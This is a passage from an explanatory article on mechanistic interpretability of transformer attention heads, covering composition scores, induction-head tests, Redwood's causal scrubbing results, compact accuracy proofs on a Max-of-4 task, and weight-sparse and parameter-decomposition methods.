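The second head shares both of $g$'s directions, but it reads weakly where $g$ writes strongly. Which score is more useful depends on whether the strengths reflect what the heads do or just how the weights are scaled. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that preprocessing the weights can substantially change the composition score even when it leaves the model's output unchanged. But a score that ignores strength counts a direction a head hardly uses as much as its main one.

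On a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel did better than the composition score. It was large for only two pairs of heads, the strongest induction head with each of two previous-token heads. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs and relatively high for many unrelated pairs.

In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers and checked how well each ranking picked out 36 heads with known roles. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly 0.25 for a random one.

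| Kind of composition | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.227 | 0.446 |
| K | 0.352 | 0.451 |
| V | 0.215 | 0.289 |

The 2021 score was no better than chance for Q and V on this test. The projection kernel was clearly better for Q and K, but two general-purpose similarity measures beat it for V, with 0.409 and 0.428. The projection kernel also performed best on average in two other models with fewer than a billion parameters each. All the known roles came from the same name-completion task, so the test could count a real connection that serves some other purpose as a mistake. Even the projection kernel missed some of the known connections, including those from induction heads to the keys of a head that suppresses repeated names.

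Other recent work analyzes individual directions within a head. *Beyond Components* (2025) applies SVD within each head and finds that separate directions of one GPT-2 head have distinct functions, so a single number per head may average over several of them. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) proposes that information passes between two tokens when they activate a matching pair of QK directions and the source also activates an OV direction, all with large singular values.

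Two further papers from 2026 also use the model's inputs. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads that contribute to a given head in GPT-2 small. For the keys of induction heads, it found previous-token heads in 98 per cent of cases, at a median rank of 3. For the queries, it found them in 36 per cent of cases, at a median rank of 10. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) converts trained models into versions without layer normalisation, which the composition score and the projection kernel both ignore. Each attention score then splits exactly into terms that pair one component of the query with one component of the key, so an analyst can measure how much K-composition contributes to a particular prediction.

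## How far a reading of the weights can be trusted

The composition and eigenvalue scores show that a two-layer model has weights suited to induction, but they don't measure how much of the model's behaviour those weights explain. Researchers have tested this by running the heads on chosen texts, replacing parts of the computation, and deriving guarantees from the weights.

### Repeated random tokens

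Elhage and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, repeated the sequence three times, and checked where the supposed induction heads attended. They scaled each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the source, because a head that finds no match attends to the start marker and moves almost no information from it. When a token recurred, the heads attended to the token that had followed it earlier. Elhage and colleagues called this "pretty strong evidence" for their hypothesis.

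The test excludes heads that copy only plausible continuations, and it shows that the behaviour survives far outside the training text.

The test gives weaker evidence about how the heads find the match. If the repeated stretch is 50 tokens long, the token to copy is always 49 positions back, so a head that attended 49 positions back regardless of the tokens would produce the same pattern. Varying the length of the stretch would reveal such a head. The test can't distinguish a head that matches one token from a head that matches three, because in a repeated stretch the earlier tokens match as well. It also doesn't show what the heads do on ordinary text, where exact repeats are rarer.

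A low induction score can also mislead, because the usual score counts only exact token matches. In a larger model that the Transformer Circuits Thread describes, induction heads in later layers perform a looser kind of induction that doesn't operate directly on tokens, so the score doesn't track it.

### Replacing what a hypothesis calls irrelevant

A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some activations don't matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests this by replacing those activations with activations from another text and measuring the loss, which should stay the same if the hypothesis is right.

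In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), Redwood applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns. They measured the loss only after tokens for which induction generally improves on bigram predictions, whether or not it helped in a particular text.

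The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. When both induction heads received a different text, the loss rose to 0.213. A hypothesis about the heads has to explain the difference of 0.053, and Redwood scored each hypothesis by the share of that difference that the altered model recovered.

The simple hypothesis is the minimal circuit, in which queries and values come only from the token embeddings, and keys come only from what the previous-token head copies from one position back. Redwood tested each claim separately, then all of them together.

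| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run unchanged for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
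| Three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The previous-token head also has "typical" and "atypical" attention | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

At 35 per cent, the loss is about 0.194, closer to the loss with scrambled induction heads than to the original model's loss. The first refinement helps because first-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes the token's representation in a predictable way that the induction heads can adapt to.

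The fourth row reflects a subtler problem. Three first-layer heads attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, wherever they are. All the copies have the same embedding, so the output is the same as if the head had attended only to the current position. But an attention pattern from another text points to the wrong positions and destroys this output. Running the heads unchanged avoids the problem but no longer tests any claim about them, and a hypothesis that made no claims would recover 100 per cent. The fifth row is more informative despite its lower score, because it specifies what the three heads do for the queries.

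The last refinement concerns the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. After "a" it tends to attend two tokens back, and it can skip an apostrophe that the tokenizer has split into two pieces. Redwood used a short list of such cases to sort positions into typical and atypical, and took replacement attention patterns only from positions of the same kind.

These percentages depend on the chosen tokens, and Redwood reports lower recovery when it includes all tokens. They still show that the minimal circuit alone explains these two heads poorly, even though most of its parts are present.

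Chris Olah replied that he and his colleagues had expected richer induction heads. The 2021 paper had presented the simple circuit only as the minimal version and had allowed for longer matches. Redwood's account partly supports him. When the researchers described the test of the simple hypothesis to several people who had worked on the induction-head research, those people guessed the result roughly correctly.

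Olah also distinguished between describing a component's one function wrongly and missing that it has several. In the first case, someone might think a neuron detects golden retrievers, then find that it responds to floppy ears on several breeds. He thought Redwood had refined the description of induction heads without showing that they do many unrelated things, and the critic who had cited Redwood's results against him conceded the point. Olah based his claim that induction is the heads' main function on informally looking at many random examples of text.

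### Guaranteed accuracy from the weights

Causal scrubbing samples replacements from real texts, so a hypothesis can pass because no damaging replacement was in the sample, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst case. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an account of a model's weights to prove lower bounds on its accuracy.

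Their main task is Max-of-4, in which the model must output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 one-layer attention-only models, each with one head and 32 dimensions. The models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

The weights have a simple structure. In the QK circuit, the attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the attended number, whatever the current number is, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The OV circuit copies the attended number, raising its logit about 21.7 above the average for the others. Position and the direct path contribute little.

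Suppose the attended number's own logit is exactly 21.7 above every other, the largest number is $m$, and the other three are all $m-1$. The head puts 53 per cent of its attention on $m$, so $m$ leads by only $(0.534 - 0.466) \times 21.7 \approx 1.5$. Entries in the direct path are about 2.5 in size, so two with opposite signs could reverse this lead. If the other three numbers are $m-2$, the lead is 12.9, too large for such entries to reverse. A short proof can therefore certify the second input from these summary figures alone, but for the first it has to use the actual entries or count the input as a failure.

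Each proof combines a calculation with a theorem that, for any weights, the calculation never returns more than the model's true accuracy. Running the calculation on one model's weights therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for that model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length mainly by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof runs the model on every input. The "cubic" proof relies on the model having only one head. Multiplying the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one by the softmax denominator gives a sum with one term per attended number. Ignoring position, the sum for "3 8 40 20" is the average of the sums for "3 3 40 20" and "8 8 40 20", so if the model is right on both of these, it must also be right on "3 8 40 20". The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers, and it handles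 position by assuming the least favourable order.

Shorter proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers. They bound parts of the calculation separately or replace a table with an approximation of low rank. The QK table suits this, because its largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13. These are the costs and guarantees, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
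|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank QK | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Low-rank QK, errors bounded by SVD alone | $2^{22}$ | 28.4% |
| Low-rank direct path | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank direct path, errors bounded by SVD alone | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
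| Low-rank QK and direct path, errors bounded by SVD alone | $2^{22}$ | 0.0003% |
| Quadratic QK | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The proofs that need the fewest operations use only 16 times fewer than the cubic proof and lose much more accuracy, although the reduction in operations would grow with the vocabulary.

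The averaging step shows how a better argument can strengthen a guarantee without extra computation. Suppose a sum has two parts that depend on the same variable. The parts are 0 and 10 when the variable is 1, and 10 and 0 when it is 2. The sum is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0. Moving the predictable variation of one part into the other before taking the minimum avoids this mismatch and doubles the guarantee in the sub-cubic proof.

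Gross and colleagues also found that when a proof approximates the QK table by a single direction, its guarantee tends to be tighter for models whose table is closer to that form. So the tightness of a bound can measure how accurate an account of the weights is. But they couldn't find a much shorter way to verify the OV circuit, and they acknowledge that they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from the proofs.

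### Small errors with no known structure

The QK table is the product of embedding, query and key matrices, each of which is also close to rank one. Approximating each matrix separately would avoid multiplying them out, but this fails because the proof must cover the worst way the approximation errors could combine.

Suppose each of the four matrices in the product leaves a small remainder that acts along one direction. Two random directions in 32 dimensions have a typical dot product of about 0.18. A proof that uses only the sizes of the remainders has to allow for a dot product of 1 at each of the three places where neighboring remainders are multiplied, which overestimates their product by a factor of about 180. In the real models, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting bound was useless.

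Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors". Multiplying out the matrices shows that the errors are harmless, but it doesn't give a short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no such explanation that a person could understand. One could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases, but this would lose some of the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

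*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate such proofs for a language model with 33 million parameters. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that describes a model's activations at many layers as a combination of a few shared features. The proof bounds the error of this description one layer at a time. If each layer can triple the error it receives and adds an error of 1, the bound after four layers is $27 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 40$. Current crosscoders have errors too large to give a useful guarantee for the full model, but the bounds are informative within a single MLP layer.

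Some of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron. A training penalty on these interactions made the crosscoder easier to approximate. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron of the second layer, the penalised crosscoder retained 63 per cent of the loss its full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 per cent for the ordinary crosscoder. The researchers' explicit formula covers MLP layers, so the result is weak evidence about attention.

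### Whether the data must be part of the explanation

All these tests use some distribution of inputs. Redwood used web text, and Gross and colleagues proved accuracy over uniformly random numbers. Shlegeris argues that this is unavoidable because, even if a one-layer model computes only bigrams and skip-trigrams, nobody can read them off the weights without knowing the data.

Shlegeris counts a parameter as understood when one can say what role it plays without learning more about the data or the other parameters. The four-string task shows why this standard is hard to meet, because the scores for A and B matter only in relation to the letters they compete with. In a language model, a large entry may never affect a prediction if its tokens always appear with another token that takes all the attention. Shlegeris therefore expects interpretability to use facts about the data instead of trying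 to avoid them.

Olah agrees that data helps, much as traces of a running program help someone to reverse-engineer it. He worries about explanations that hold only on a narrow set of inputs, because he wants to know whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike its training data. He recalls studying how language models do arithmetic by giving them only arithmetic expressions as input. He found interesting patterns at once, but on the full training data, the components he had identified were often mainly doing other things. He stresses that this investigation was casual and much less rigorous than causal scrubbing.

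He would sometimes rather study a toy model trained on a narrow task than a language model's behavior on the same narrow slice of text. An explanation of the toy model at least covers everything it was trained to do, although it may not carry over to real models.

Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. The weights determine a one-layer model's output on every text, including untested ones, but reading them doesn't reveal which texts occur, so it can't show which entries matter in practice. Olah accepts a version of this point for "keep ... in bay". He considers it a mistake only because of the domain, and as valid as any other skip-trigram in an impartial account of the mechanism. He suggests starting with a general account and then applying it to a particular distribution. Listing how strongly tokens attract attention and which tokens occur together would show which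 skip-trigrams block others.

This answers Shlegeris in principle, but it requires an account of the whole model that is short enough to use, and nobody has one even for a one-layer language model. The research on induction heads doesn't clearly support either Olah or Shlegeris. The heads work on random tokens, as Olah would hope of a general mechanism, but one of Redwood's refinements, which raised the recovery from 86 to 89 per cent, relies on details of English punctuation and tokenization.

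### Equal accuracy with different internals

Even a correct account of one model may not apply to another that performs equally well. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on balanced brackets, which are strings such as "[()]" but not "([)]", where the brackets close in the wrong order. The textbook method keeps a stack of open brackets, so a natural guess is that the model attends to the last unmatched open bracket.

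All the models reached at least 97 per cent accuracy at choosing the right closing bracket, but most of their attention patterns didn't look like a stack. Wen and colleagues compared 40 random initialisations by adding up the squared differences between their attention weights on the same string. The average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to output only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24, so a more constrained design can make the solutions much more alike.

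They also prove that attention can be completely uniform. The value vectors of a matched pair can be exact opposites, so the pair cancels in the average. Only the unmatched brackets remain, and an MLP computes which one to close next. The attention pattern then reveals nothing about the algorithm, because the value vectors and the MLP implement it. An attention-only model has no MLP, so the construction doesn't directly apply to it.

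Another theorem shows that inspecting a single weight matrix can't always reveal which function a transformer computes. Setting selected weights to zero in a large enough random transformer can produce close approximations of two quite different smaller transformers, and the two results can agree exactly on any one chosen matrix. The theorem doesn't cover path expansion, which multiplies matrices together along whole routes through the network. It also shows only that such networks exist, not that training produces them.

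Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict efforts to reverse-engineer a particular model, such as Elhage and colleagues' work. The models performed equally well on strings like those in training, but their internal differences mattered on longer ones. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long, accuracy varied, and models in which matched pairs came closer to cancelling tended to do better. Training the models to give the same predictions after an extra balanced prefix improved both the cancellation and the accuracy.

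### Making the weights easier to read

Researchers can also train a model to have simpler weights from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which training forces most weights to zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

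*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. The results don't isolate attention, and an explanation of a sparse model may not apply to a model trained in the usual way.

Parameter decomposition can be applied to existing models. It splits the weight matrices into a sum of simpler pieces and tries to find pieces such that each prediction needs only a few of them. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied a version of this method to a toy model with an induction head and recovered the expected two-step circuit. This is a useful check on the method because the right answer was known in advance.

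*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) extends the approach to a language model. The pieces that a prediction doesn't need must be removable in any combination without changing the output, and training includes an adversarial search for combinations that do change it. This is closer to the worst-case reasoning of a compact proof than random replacement is, but the search can miss a damaging combination, so it doesn't guarantee that none exists.

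The interpretability company Goodfire reports using the method on a model with 67 million parameters and finding algorithms in its attention layers, even when they were spread across several heads. One example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is attention to the previous token, the first step of induction. When several heads carry out this step together, an analyst who scores heads one at a time could underestimate it or miss it. The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by editing its weights by hand, without further training. In a forum post about the paper, they call the approach more or less ready for larger models, though they have so far demonstrated it only on a small one.
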